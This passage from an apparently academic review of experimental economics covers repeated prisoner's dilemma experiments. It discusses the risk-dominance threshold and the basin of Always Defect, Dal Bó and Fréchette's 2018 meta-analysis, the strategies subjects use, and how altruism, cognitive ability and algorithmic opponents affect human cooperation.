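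Other pairs of games have the same risk-dominance threshold but different equilibrium thresholds. In one pair, played at δ = 0.75, the first game has g = 2 and ℓ = 2, and the second has g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3.5. The equilibrium threshold is twice as high in the first game. If only the temptation g mattered, the second game should produce much more cooperation.

Blonski and colleagues report that their criterion, which gives the same critical value as the risk-dominance threshold, strongly predicted behaviour. Dal Bó and Fréchette, citing an earlier version of the work, describe its central finding as an effect of the sucker's payoff on cooperation. This finding supported Blonski and Spagnolo's theoretical objection that the equilibrium condition leaves out that payoff. Most treatments had only a single session of 20 people, and in Dal Bó and Fréchette's sessions, groups playing under the same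 rules sometimes behaved quite differently. The pattern across treatments is therefore stronger evidence than a comparison of any two.

Other researchers soon took up the higher threshold. In *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, Breitmoser (2012) called its detection a recent advance and described it as the point where laboratory subjects begin to cooperate predictably, well above the point where Grim becomes an equilibrium. Cooperation above this threshold is not universal, since about half of Dal Bó and Fréchette's experienced subjects still played Always Defect in one of the risk-dominant treatments.

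## The meta-analysis of 2018

A result from a few sessions in one laboratory may depend on the particular students, instructions or payoffs used. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore obtained the original data from 15 papers, converted every game to the same scale of g and ℓ, and analysed the individual choices together. Their survey circulated as a manuscript in March 2016 and appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in 2018.

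The pooled data cover 2,415 subjects, who made 157,170 choices in 32 treatments, each with a different combination of δ, g and ℓ. The manuscript contains the detailed results, and its totals match those of the published article. Mengel, Orlandi and Weidenholzer (2022) reanalysed the data in *Match length realization and cooperation in indefinitely repeated games* and cited the article for the same 141 sessions and 2,415 participants.

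To qualify, an economics paper had to have subjects play a fixed prisoner's dilemma, see exactly what their partners did, and keep the same partner throughout a supergame. The game had to be one-shot or continue with a constant, known probability. The paper's data had to be available, and it had to have appeared before 2014 unless Dal Bó or Fréchette had written it. When subjects went through several treatments, Dal Bó and Fréchette kept only the first, so that habits from one treatment could not affect the results of another.

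This last rule excluded Dal Bó's useful comparison of two similar games at δ = 0.5, because his subjects had always played another treatment first.

Dal Bó and Fréchette concentrate on round 1 of each supergame. Supergames with a random ending have different lengths, which makes averages over all rounds hard to compare, and from round 2 onwards a subject's choice depends on what her partner has done. They report results for supergame 1, when subjects had no experience, and for supergame 7, the latest that every treatment reached. They add supergame 15 as a check, though only 14 of the 32 treatments and 1,030 subjects reached it.

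### Cooperation on either side of the thresholds

| Share cooperating in round 1 | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 36% | 16% | 20% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 54% | 56% | 63% |

The first two rows divide the subjects by whether cooperation is an equilibrium in their treatment, and the last two divide the same subjects by risk dominance. The gap between the first two groups grows from 17 percentage points in supergame 1 to 35 in supergame 7. With practice, people mostly learnt to stop cooperating where cooperation is not an equilibrium. Average cooperation fell by 20 points in those treatments and hardly changed in the others.

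The small recovery from 14% to 17% is misleading, because the two averages come from different groups of subjects. Dal Bó and Fréchette also looked separately at the subjects who reached supergame 15. Among them, cooperation fell from 44% to 22% to 17% where it was not an equilibrium.

The equilibrium group includes every treatment in which cooperation is risk dominant, so its average of about 50% combines two different kinds of game. We can separate them by subtracting the subjects in the risk-dominant treatments from the equilibrium group. For the 1,030 subjects who reached supergame 15, this gives the following.

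| Region | Subjects | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not an equilibrium | 144 | 44% | 22% | 17% |
| Equilibrium, not risk dominant | 220 | 43% | 24% | 23% |
| Risk dominant | 666 | 56% | 54% | 63% |

Experienced subjects cooperated only 6 percentage points more when cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant than when it was not an equilibrium. Chance could easily produce such a difference in groups of this size. When cooperation was also risk dominant, the rate was another 40 points higher. Dal Bó and Fréchette likewise conclude that when cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant, people cooperate about as often as they do in one-shot games. Most of the apparent effect of the equilibrium condition in the pooled data therefore comes from games in which cooperation is also risk dominant.

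### Differences within each region

Averages for whole regions don't show the large differences between treatments. The table below lists cooperation rates for supergame 7 from Dal Bó and Fréchette, and basins calculated with the formula given earlier.

| δ | g | ℓ | Region | Basin of Always Defect | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 1.17 | Not an equilibrium | 1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 1.86 | Not an equilibrium | 1 | 15% |
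| 0 | 0.33 | 0.11 | Not an equilibrium | 1 | 42% |
| 0.75 | 1 | 8 | Equilibrium, not risk dominant | 0.80 | 0% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | Equilibrium, not risk dominant | 0.67 | 32% |
| 0.875 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Risk dominant | 0.35 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.17 | Risk dominant | 0.35 | 57% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | Risk dominant | 0.11 | 70% |
| 0.875 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Risk dominant | 0.05 | 86% |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.11 | Risk dominant | 0.01 | 87% |

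Two of the risk-dominant treatments have δ = 0.875 and fairly small temptations to defect. In the one where the sucker's loss is a third of the benefit of cooperating, 86% of subjects cooperated, compared with 30% where the loss is three and a half times the benefit. Only four of the 32 treatments reached 70% cooperation by supergame 7, and the basin of Always Defect was below 0.14 in all four. High cooperation in these data required much more than risk dominance, which allows a basin of up to 0.5.

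The one-shot game with 42% cooperation is an outlier. Its 36 subjects had already played six times and could gain nothing from a partner's future goodwill, yet they cooperated more often than subjects in several games where cooperation was risk dominant. They had little to gain by defecting. Against a cooperator, defecting added only a third of the benefit of mutual cooperation, and against a defector it saved a ninth of that benefit. Mild concern for the other player would be enough to outweigh these amounts.

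### Three measures of how favourable a game is

A yes-or-no condition leaves this much unexplained, so the next step is to measure by how much a game meets it. Dal Bó and Fréchette compare three measures. The first is the amount by which δ exceeds the equilibrium threshold, δ − g/(1 + g). The second is the amount by which δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold, δ − (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ). Each of these is negative when δ is below the threshold. The third is the basin of Always Defect.

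For each measure, they estimated one slope for the games that meet the relevant condition and another for those that don't, and they allowed cooperation to jump at the boundary. For the basin, the relevant condition is risk dominance. The table gives the estimated change in cooperation, in percentage points, when the measure rises by 0.1.

| Measure | Condition met, supergame 7 | Condition not met, supergame 7 | Condition met, supergame 15 | Condition not met, supergame 15 |
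|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ minus equilibrium threshold | +7.5 | +5.7 | +9.8 | −3.5 |
| δ minus risk-dominance threshold | +10.3 | +2.4 | +16.8 | +2.4 |
| Basin of Always Defect | −9.0 | −4.3 | −11.4 | −3.4 |

By supergame 15, all three slopes for games that meet the condition differ reliably from zero, while none of the slopes for games that fail it does. A more favourable game therefore brings more cooperation mainly once the game has passed the threshold. Cooperation also jumps by 11 or 12 points at the risk-dominance threshold when distance is measured from that threshold, but there is no reliable jump at the equilibrium threshold.

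Dal Bó and Fréchette write that by supergame 15 the basin affects cooperation only where cooperation is risk dominant. The slope is significant there and not elsewhere, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests, because a direct test of whether the two slopes differ gives a p-value of 0.10. The same test for the distance from the risk-dominance threshold gives a p-value below 0.0001.

Of the three measures, distance from the equilibrium threshold is the easiest to rule out as the best predictor of cooperation, because it ignores the sucker's loss, and people cooperate less when that loss is larger. The other two are much harder to tell apart. Their correlation is −0.92 across the pooled data in supergame 7, so a game that looks favourable on one almost always looks favourable on the other. This correlation is due to the games experimenters happened to choose, and Dal Bó and Fréchette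 recommend new experiments that can distinguish between the two measures.

They prefer the basin on theoretical grounds. The boundary between games that are risk dominant and games that are not is curved in δ, g and ℓ. Two games might be equally far from it if we measure the distance in δ but not if we measure it in g, and the theory gives no reason to prefer δ. The basin avoids this choice because it is a probability, not a distance.

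The two measures do rank a few treatments differently. In a long game with δ = 0.9, g = 2.57 and ℓ = 1.86, the basin is 0.22 and δ exceeds the risk-dominance threshold by 0.08. In a short game with δ = 0.5, g = 0.09 and ℓ = 0.57, the basin is larger, at 0.38, but δ exceeds the threshold by slightly more, about 0.1. The basin therefore predicts more cooperation in the long game, while the distance from the threshold predicts slightly more in the short one. In supergame 7, 30% of subjects cooperated in the long game and 49% in the short one. But when Dal Bó and Fréchette asked subjects for complete strategies in a 2015 experiment, fewer chose Always Defect in the long game (14% against 25%). One pair of games can't show which measure predicts better, particularly when the answer may change with experience.

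### What experience changes

Dal Bó and Fréchette measured the effect of δ separately from that of the payoffs with a probit model, which estimates how the probability of cooperating depends on δ, g and ℓ together. They then used the model to predict what Roth and Murnighan's subjects would have done in 1978 with more practice.

| Share cooperating in round 1 | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
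| Observed in 1978 | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Predicted, supergame 1 | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Predicted, supergame 7 | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Predicted, supergame 15 | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 increased cooperation by about 17 percentage points in the 1978 experiment. The model predicts an increase of about 14 points for inexperienced subjects, 39 in supergame 7 and 61 in supergame 15. However, the 1978 subjects cooperated far less overall than the model predicts for beginners. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that the programmed opponents and the prize for the best player might explain this difference. Still, the first supergames of modern experiments show the same weak effect of δ that had puzzled Roth.

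High cooperation in round 1 could be followed by a collapse later in the supergame, as happens in games with a known last round. Dal Bó and Fréchette checked this by estimating how often both players cooperated in the last round they played, and still found the effect of δ.

They next examined what made individual subjects change their behaviour, using 45,991 round 1 choices and controlling for the features of each game. As in the 2011 experiment, a subject whose last partner had opened with cooperation was more likely to cooperate with the next one, here by 12 points. Long supergames also increased cooperation in the next supergame, by about 6 points more after 15 rounds than after five. The average supergame lasted only 3.12 rounds, so most differences in length had much smaller effects.

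The effect of length is puzzling, since the subjects knew δ and, in Dal Bó's experiment, mostly understood what it implied. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that the effect may come from the minority who misjudged the expected length, or that people may need to experience a long cooperative relationship before they appreciate its value.

The 2018 meta-analysis left open whether early supergames matter more than later ones. Mengel and colleagues studied this question using the 103 sessions in its data with repeated play, dividing each session into thirds. When more than two thirds of the supergames in the first third were at least as long as the theoretical median, subjects cooperated in 46% of later supergames, compared with 32% otherwise. The difference was still 10 percentage points after they controlled for δ and the basin of Always Defect. Early supergames influenced behaviour at the end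 of a session at least as much as those in the middle did.

According to estimates in the meta-analysis, a run of long supergames raises cooperation most where it is already robust. It adds about 20 points when the basin is 0.1 and nothing when the basin is around 0.75. A player who keeps meeting defectors presumably learns little about the benefits of cooperation from playing them for longer.

Everyone in a session experiences the same sequence of game lengths, and each treatment in a paper had between one and ten such sequences. Part of the difference between two treatments in the pooled results may therefore be due to chance. The problem is worst in treatments with a single session. These include eight of the nine treatments in Blonski and colleagues' experiment, among them the two where almost nobody cooperated.

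In the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette found no reliable difference in round 1 cooperation between experiments that rematched people at random, those that never paired the same two people twice, and those that also ruled out indirect influence through a chain of partners. This result bears on the objection that subjects might treat a whole session as one long game.

Subjects who cooperated in the first round of a session were 29 percentage points more likely to cooperate later, even after controls for the game and for recent experience, but the meta-analysis could not explain why.

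### Which strategies people use

A subject who cooperates in the first round may intend to punish a defection immediately, punish it forever (the Grim strategy) or ignore it. But an experimenter sees only what the subject did, so two Grim players who cooperate in every round look the same as two players who would cooperate whatever the other did.

Dal Bó and Fréchette rely mainly on strategy frequency estimation, which they had developed for their 2011 experiment. The researcher starts with a list of strategies and assumes that each subject uses one of them in every supergame but departs from it by mistake with some probability ε. If a strategy matches c of a subject's choices and fails to match m of them, the probability of her choices under that strategy is

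(1 − ε)^c × ε^m.

The researcher averages these probabilities over the list, weighting each strategy by its assumed share of the population, and multiplies the results across subjects. A computer then finds the shares and the mistake rate that make the observed choices most probable.

Suppose a subject has made 20 choices, of which Grim fails to match one and Always Cooperate fails to match four. With a mistake rate of 5%, her choices are 19³, or nearly 7,000, times as probable under Grim as under Always Cooperate. A few revealing supergames are therefore enough for the method to tell the two strategies apart, even if both players cooperated throughout all the others. Researchers usually apply the method only to the later part of a session, when people change their behaviour less.

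The method's main weakness is that it considers only the strategies the researcher lists. If the list omits a popular strategy, most of that strategy's share goes to the listed strategy that most resembles it. Two studies give reason to trust the method when the list is adequate. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested it in 2012 on simulated players whose strategies they knew, and it recovered those strategies. In Dal Bó and Fréchette's 2015 experiment, subjects both played the game and specified complete strategies, and the estimates from their choices agreed with the strategies they had specified.

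That experiment gave the following shares. The remaining subjects chose other strategies.

| δ | g | ℓ | Basin of Always Defect | Always Defect | Grim | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 1 | 53% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.75 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.81 | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 25% | 36% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.22 | 14% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 12% | 35% | 30% |
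| 0.95 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.10 | 22% | 6% | 25% |

Always Defect becomes rarer as its basin shrinks, except in the last row, where only 36 subjects played about seven supergames each. Grim and tit-for-tat together gain most of the share that Always Defect loses.

Dal Bó and Fréchette combine these six treatments with eleven from five other papers. They find that Always Defect, Grim and tit-for-tat together account for most subjects in 15 of the 17 treatments, and for at least 70% in 11. The estimated share of Always Cooperate is 8% or less in every treatment except the one with δ = 0.875 and g = ℓ = 0.33, where it is 24%. Few subjects in any treatment play win-stay-lose-shift, which did well in evolutionary simulations.

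People thus support cooperation by punishing defection, as the theory requires, but they also use punishments that a self-interested player would not carry out. Tit-for-tat, for example, is popular although it is not subgame perfect. The equilibrium threshold can predict roughly when people cooperate, even if it does not describe how they reason.

Breitmoser disputes that experienced players use these fixed strategies. He argues that after round 1 most of them choose partly at random, with probabilities that depend on what happened in the previous round. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that, after the first four supergames, five strategies (Always Defect, Always Cooperate, Grim, tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat) fit 84% of play without error in supergames of more than one round, and 79% in supergames of more than two.

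An exact fit is easy to achieve in a short supergame. In a supergame of two rounds, there are eight possible combinations of a subject's two choices and her partner's first choice, and six of them fit at least one of the five strategies. The figure for longer supergames is therefore more informative. Dal Bó and Fréchette add that the five strategies still fit most play in every treatment, no matter how long a supergame must be to be counted. The longest had 44 rounds, and random choices would hardly ever imitate a simple strategy for that long. This is strong evidence that simple rules describe most play, though some of the rest may still be random.

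### Leaving out the authors' own experiments

Dal Bó or Fréchette had co-written six of the 15 papers, and those six supplied 73% of the subjects and 67% of the choices. If something about their laboratories or instructions made people unusually responsive to incentives, the pooled results would reflect it. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore repeated the analysis with only the other papers.

| Share cooperating, other authors' papers | Supergame 1 | Supergame 7 | Supergame 15 |
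|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 42% | 25% | 21% |
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 52% | 49% | 59% |
| Cooperation is not risk dominant | 43% | 23% | 31% |
| Cooperation is risk dominant | 53% | 56% | 62% |

The pattern holds in supergame 7, where the relation between cooperation and the basin is a little clearer than in the full data. Where cooperation was risk dominant, a basin larger by 0.1 was associated with 14 points less cooperation, and elsewhere the basin's size made no difference. The prediction for Roth and Murnighan's game in supergame 7 is also almost unchanged, rising from 31% at the lowest δ to 69% at the highest.

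The check is much weaker by supergame 15, when only 270 subjects in six treatments remain. The predicted effect of δ in Roth and Murnighan's game shrinks to 13 points, from 72% to 85%, and the relation with the basin disappears. Either effect would have been very hard to detect in these data, because the continuation probability was 0.75 or 0.8 for all but 14 subjects, who played one-shot games.

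The numbers behind the top row are even smaller. From the list of treatments, we calculate that the row covers 67 subjects in supergames 1 and 7, 47 of whom played one-shot games. The other 20 took part in a single session of Blonski and colleagues' experiment, and five of them cooperated in supergame 7. In supergame 15 the row covers 14 people in one-shot games, three of whom cooperated. Outside the authors' own work, the Blonski session is therefore the only evidence in the pool on repeated games in which cooperation is not an equilibrium.

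### Where the human yardstick is thin

The full dataset has the same shortage. The group in which cooperation is not an equilibrium has 795 subjects, but 681 of them played one-shot games, and 424 of those come from one paper. Only 114 played a repeated game, with just two sets of parameters, both with δ = 0.5.

| δ | g | ℓ | Equilibrium threshold | Subjects | Cooperation, supergame 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
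| 0.5 | 2.57 | 1.86 | 0.72 | 94 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 20 | 25% |

Together, about 17% of these subjects cooperated in supergame 7, against about 13% of those in one-shot games. The pooled figure of 14% therefore describes both groups fairly well, even though it mostly measures one-shot play. Taking turns cannot explain the cooperation in the repeated games either. In the first game, a player who gave way first would lose about as much as she could expect to gain later, and in the second she would lose more than she could expect to gain.

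The pooled data don't show how people behave when a game is likely to last but the temptation to defect is too large for cooperation to be an equilibrium. At δ = 0.75, for example, this requires a g above 3, and no treatment in the dataset has one. Such a game would be a harder test of whether people follow the incentives, because its expected length alone may lead them to think cooperation is worthwhile. In an experiment outside the pool with δ = 0.75, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel changed the payoffs partway through so that mutual cooperation stopped being an equilibrium, although taking turns still was one. Cooperation fell quickly and substantially, according to Dal Bó and Fréchette. But those subjects had already learnt to play a game more favourable to cooperation, and the sudden change may have drawn more attention to the incentives than a constant game would.

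Anyone who compares an AI agent with these people should therefore match the game as well as the region. The 14% figure is a reasonable standard for an agent in a one-shot game, or in a repeated game with an even chance of continuing and a large temptation to defect. It also comes from people who had already played six supergames and seen the results. In the first supergame, 34% of subjects cooperated where it was not an equilibrium, so an agent with no experience that cooperates a third of the time behaves much as people do at the same stage. The pooled data include no human rate to compare with that of an agent that cooperates at δ = 0.9 when g is 10.

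## Altruism, ability and computer opponents, 2012 to 2024

People who face the same payoffs and the same chance of another round still behave differently. Some may care what their partners earn, some may understand better which strategy earns the most, and some may expect more cooperation from their partners. These differences are hard to identify from choices in an ordinary experiment, because an altruist, a selfish player who reasons well and an optimist may all start by cooperating. Researchers have tried to separate them by measuring generosity in a different game, testing how well subjects reason, and replacing the human partner with a computer.

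### What altruism predicts

Suppose a player adds α times her partner's payoff to her own. At α = 0.2, she would give up one point if doing so earned her partner more than five. Her payoffs in a single round become the following.

| Altruist's payoff | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 + α | −ℓ + α(1 + g) |
| Defect | 1 + g − αℓ | 0 |

If the game lasts one round and her partner cooperates, cooperating is at least as good for her as defecting when 1 + α ≥ 1 + g − αℓ, which rearranges to

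α ≥ g/(1 + ℓ).

In the 5-3-1-0 game, where g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, she would have to value her partner's earnings two thirds as much as her own.

A less generous player may still cooperate if the game is repeated. Against a Grim partner, cooperating throughout is worth (1 + α)/(1 − δ) to her, while defecting is worth 1 + g − αℓ in the first round and nothing afterwards. Her equilibrium threshold is therefore

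δ ≥ (g − α(1 + ℓ)) / (1 + g − αℓ).

The same comparison against a partner who is equally likely to play Grim or Always Defect gives the risk-dominance threshold:

δ ≥ 1 − (1 + α) / ((1 − α)(1 + g + ℓ)).

Both formulas reduce to the earlier ones when α is zero. For the 5-3-1-0 game they give these values.

| α | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
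| 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The risk-dominance threshold falls faster because altruism also reduces the loss from being cheated. A player who defects against a cooperator earns 2 in scaled units. A cooperator with α = 0.2 counts 0.4 of that as her own, so her loss shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1. At δ = 0.6, a selfish player needs a 50% chance of meeting a Grim partner, while this altruist needs only about 8%.

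The table stops at 0.25 because the formulas do not apply when α is above ℓ/(1 + g). A player with α above this level would rather cooperate with a defector than defect as well. Mutual defection is then not an equilibrium of the single round, and Grim's threat to defect forever is no longer credible.

A moderate preference thus moves the thresholds, but players still respond to incentives. A player with α = 0.2 defects at δ = 0.3 even if she knows that her partner plays Grim, but cooperates with the same partner at δ = 0.4. She behaves differently from a selfish player only when δ lies between their thresholds. If the future is valuable enough for selfish people to cooperate too, we should not expect generous people to stand out.

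An altruistic player can't sustain mutual cooperation alone, because δ must also be above her partner's threshold. But Duffy and colleagues, citing James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson, point out that selfish players who believe others are altruistic will cooperate more.

According to the single-round formulas, a small amount of altruism could explain the 42% cooperation rate in one of the pooled one-shot games. In that game, g = 0.33 and ℓ = 0.11, so someone will cooperate with a cooperator if her α is at least about 0.3, and with a defector if it is at least 0.08. The corresponding values are 0.38 and 0.64 in the one-shot game where 5% cooperated, so someone unsure what her partner will do needs far more altruism to cooperate there.

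### Do generous people cooperate more?

*Who Cooperates in Repeated Games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) compared how the same people behaved in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a dictator game, where one person decides how to divide money with a stranger. The 278 subjects, mainly students from the Boston area, first played the repeated game for about eleven supergames. Each then divided $6 with someone who had not taken part. The recipient could not reward or punish them, so they had no strategic reason to give. About 45% gave something, and the average gift was $1.07.

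In the repeated game, cooperating cost a subject 2 units and gave her partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the treatment. g and ℓ were therefore equal, ranging from 2 in the least favourable treatment to 1/3 in the most favourable. The continuation probability was 7/8, which would normally make cooperation risk dominant in all four treatments. But the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8, and a subject could not tell whether her partner had meant to defect. The same three researchers had shown in 2012 that, with these errors, Always Defect is the only equilibrium when cooperating gives the partner 3 units. In the other treatments, strategies that start by cooperating can still be in equilibrium.

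Dreber and colleagues analysed the last four supergames of each session. In the treatment without a cooperative equilibrium, subjects who gave money in the dictator game cooperated more over all rounds (p = 0.045). In the other treatments, the estimated effect was about a quarter as large and could easily have been due to chance. Subjects who gave nothing were also estimated to be more likely than givers to play Always Defect when cooperation was not an equilibrium, but if anything less likely to do so when it was (p = 0.059). Selfish subjects apparently chose whichever action earned them more.

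This is roughly what the altruism formulas predict, but the statistical support is weak. Only 72 subjects played the treatment in which giving mattered, and giving predicted their first-round choices only after Dreber and colleagues controlled for characteristics such as age, gender and field of study. The difference between giving's effect in that treatment and its effect in the others was also significant only with these controls. The main result weakened (p = 0.086) when they used the amount given instead of whether a subject gave at all. Giving had no clear effect in the other treatments, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

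Dreber and colleagues then asked which motives could produce the strategies they saw. Altruism could explain the cooperation in the least favourable treatment, but it implied more cooperation than they observed in the more favourable ones. If an altruist values each unit her partner receives at α units of her own, she is willing to pay 2 units to give her partner 3 when α is at least 2/3, and to give her partner 8 when α is at least 1/4. People altruistic enough to cooperate unconditionally in the least favourable treatment should therefore do so in all the others, but some subjects still played Always Defect in those treatments.

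A dislike of unequal outcomes explained people's choices no better. In a model by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, players lose utility when they earn less than their partner and, to a smaller degree, when they earn more. With Fehr and Schmidt's recommended values, the model favours Always Defect in the treatment without a cooperative equilibrium, so it can't explain why people cooperated there. In the other treatments it favours suspicious tit-for-tat, which hardly anyone played.

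The subjects' own accounts also suggest that they cooperated out of self-interest. In every treatment, a large majority rated earning the most in the long run as a more important reason to cooperate than helping the other player, doing the right thing or not upsetting anyone. People who have just spent an hour playing for money may well describe their motives in terms of money, so I put less weight on these ratings than on the subjects' choices.

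In this experiment, experienced subjects still opened with cooperation 54% of the time in the treatment where Always Defect was the only equilibrium, compared with 75% to 79% in the other treatments. The 54% rate is hard to explain by long-run earnings alone. The pooled rate of 14% comes mostly from one-shot games, whereas supergames here lasted eight rounds on average, and cooperation would have been risk dominant without the errors. Few subjects can have calculated that the errors destroy the cooperative equilibrium. Some may have followed a rule that works well when partners' choices are easy to observe.

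### A computer that plays Grim

Duffy and colleagues removed both altruism and doubt about the partner by having subjects play against a computer that they knew played Grim. The screen showed what the computer would do in the coming round, and subjects had no obvious reason to care about its earnings. The one right answer was therefore to cooperate in every round if δ was above 0.5 and to defect in every round if it was below.

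One hundred undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, took part online. They had to pass a quiz on the payoffs, the computer's strategy and the continuation probability. Each then played 24 supergames, four at each of six values of δ. Only two values, 0.67 and 0.7, were above the threshold.

First-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Duffy and colleagues observe that people respond much less to δ when they play each other, and they attribute the difference to the removal of strategic uncertainty. Their design may explain part of the difference, because each subject saw δ change from one supergame to the next, which draws attention to it, whereas most subjects in the pooled data faced only one value.

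Subjects can respond strongly to δ without responding correctly. The table below compares a subject's expected gain or loss from cooperating throughout a supergame, calculated from the payoffs, with the estimated change in cooperation relative to δ = 0.1. The estimates cover all rounds and control for the round number and any earlier defection.

| δ | Cooperating throughout minus defecting throughout | Increase in cooperation from δ = 0.1 |
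|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −40 points | |
| 0.25 | −30 points | 23 percentage points |
| 0.33 | −23 points | 31 percentage points |
| 0.4 | −15 points | 47 percentage points |
| 0.67 | +46 points | 66 percentage points |
| 0.7 | +60 points | 69 percentage points |

Cooperation rose by 47 percentage points between δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.4, although defecting was the right choice at both. It rose by only 19 points between 0.4 and 0.67, where the right choice changes. If subjects had worked out the threshold, the larger rise would have been between 0.4 and 0.67. Most seem to have understood that a longer future makes cooperation more attractive, but not how long it has to be for cooperation to be the right choice. They also made fewer mistakes when mistakes cost more. Cooperating cost an expected 15 points, worth 15 cents, at δ = 0.4 and 40 points at δ = 0.1.

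Overall, subjects cooperated in round 1 in 48% of supergames, when they should have done so in 33%. If they cooperated about as often at 0.67 as at 0.7, as the estimates suggest, they must have cooperated in round 1 about a third of the time when δ was below the threshold. Inexperienced people in the pooled data cooperated with human partners at about the same rate when cooperation was not an equilibrium. The games differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but the result still means that cooperation at this rate need not involve any concern for a partner.

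People also made errors in the other direction. About a quarter of first-round choices at δ = 0.7 were defections, although defecting meant giving up 60 expected points and the computer was certain to cooperate. Distrust therefore can't fully explain why people defect on each other in games that favour cooperation.

### Mistakes and reasoning ability

Once a subject defects, Grim defects for the rest of the supergame, so the subject can't gain by cooperating again. Yet 52% of subjects did this at least once, and 24% did it in three or more of the 17 supergames that lasted long enough to allow it. Duffy and colleagues suggest that some may have been checking that the computer behaved as described, or may have pressed the wrong button. Someone who keeps doing it probably hasn't understood the game or isn't paying attention.

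Other subjects cooperated for a few rounds and then defected for good, which Duffy and colleagues call "sniping". With a constant δ, this can't be optimal either. It would raise a subject's earnings only if they could guess which round would be the last. Perfect guesses would have earned 4,680 points over the session, compared with 4,050 for the optimal policy and 3,835 for the average subject. Only two of the 100 subjects followed the optimal policy in every supergame, and 16 earned less than they would have by making the same choice in every round of the session.

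Before the games, each subject answered seven questions from a cognitive reflection test, which uses problems with a tempting but wrong answer. Each additional correct answer was associated with about 26 more points over the session. Higher scorers did not cooperate more or less than others overall, but they better judged when to cooperate, and they were less likely to cooperate after defecting.

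Duffy and colleagues explain this with a simple model of attention. A subject starts with a default view of how well cooperation pays, formed outside the laboratory. Thinking about the game gives her a second estimate, which is correct apart from random error. She combines the two:

belief = λ × (estimate from thinking) + (1 − λ) × (default).

The weight λ is σ²_p/(σ²_p + σ²_i), where σ²_p measures how unsure she is of her default and σ²_i measures how error-prone her thinking is. Someone who reasons accurately has a λ near 1 and follows the incentives, while someone who makes many errors rightly falls back on her default.

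Subjects who scored above the median did respond more strongly to δ. Among the rest, those who described themselves as more patient cooperated more, although patience should not matter in a game that lasts a few minutes. This fits the model, but Duffy and colleagues originally planned to measure the default by asking subjects how often they expected to cooperate. They switched to patience, one of seven personality questions, because it fitted better. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Self-reported altruism had no positive effect on cooperation, as one would expect if people do not feel generous towards a computer.

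In games between people, ability appears to raise cooperation. Duffy and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos in which more intelligent players cooperated more, made fewer mistakes and earned more. This is compatible with the result against the Grim computer if ability helps people work out which choice earns more. Defecting was the right choice in 16 of the 24 supergames against that computer, so there was no reason for better reasoning to increase cooperation overall.

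Mistakes are harder to identify when both players are human, because the best choice depends on what the other will do. Proto and his co-authors treated a defection right after mutual cooperation as an error, but Duffy and colleagues object that it may be an attempt to snipe. Of the seven subjects who sniped most often in their own experiment, only one ever cooperated after defecting, so the other six were probably not confused.

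### Replacing human partners with algorithms

A computer that plays Grim differs from a human opponent both in being a machine and in being perfectly consistent. Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) separated these differences in *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*. They recruited 1,847 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and gave each of them one of three kinds of opponent for ten supergames. Some played other participants. Some played an imitator, an algorithm that picked a human player at random for each supergame and copied what that person had done in similar situations. The rest played an optimizer, an algorithm that had learnt to earn as much as possible against the imitator. Participants knew which kind of opponent they faced.

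The payoffs were T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0, so g = 0.6 and ℓ = 0.8. Cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.375 and risk dominant when δ is at least about 0.58. Blonski and colleagues used continuation probabilities of 0.4, 0.55 and 0.85. Their regressions give the following first-round cooperation rates for human participants in supergames 4 to 10. The basins come from the formula given earlier.

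| δ | Basin of Always Defect | Against humans | Against the imitator | Against the optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 41% | 26% | 10% |
| 0.55 | 0.56 | 53% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.85 | 0.14 | 77% | 65% | 57% |

The imitator opened with cooperation about as often as people did, because it drew on their choices. Participants still cooperated 11 to 23 percentage points less with it than with each other. They may have cared less about its earnings, which the experimenters kept. They may also have expected a machine to be less cooperative. But the gap widened over the ten supergames, and experience should have narrowed it if a mistaken expectation were the whole explanation.

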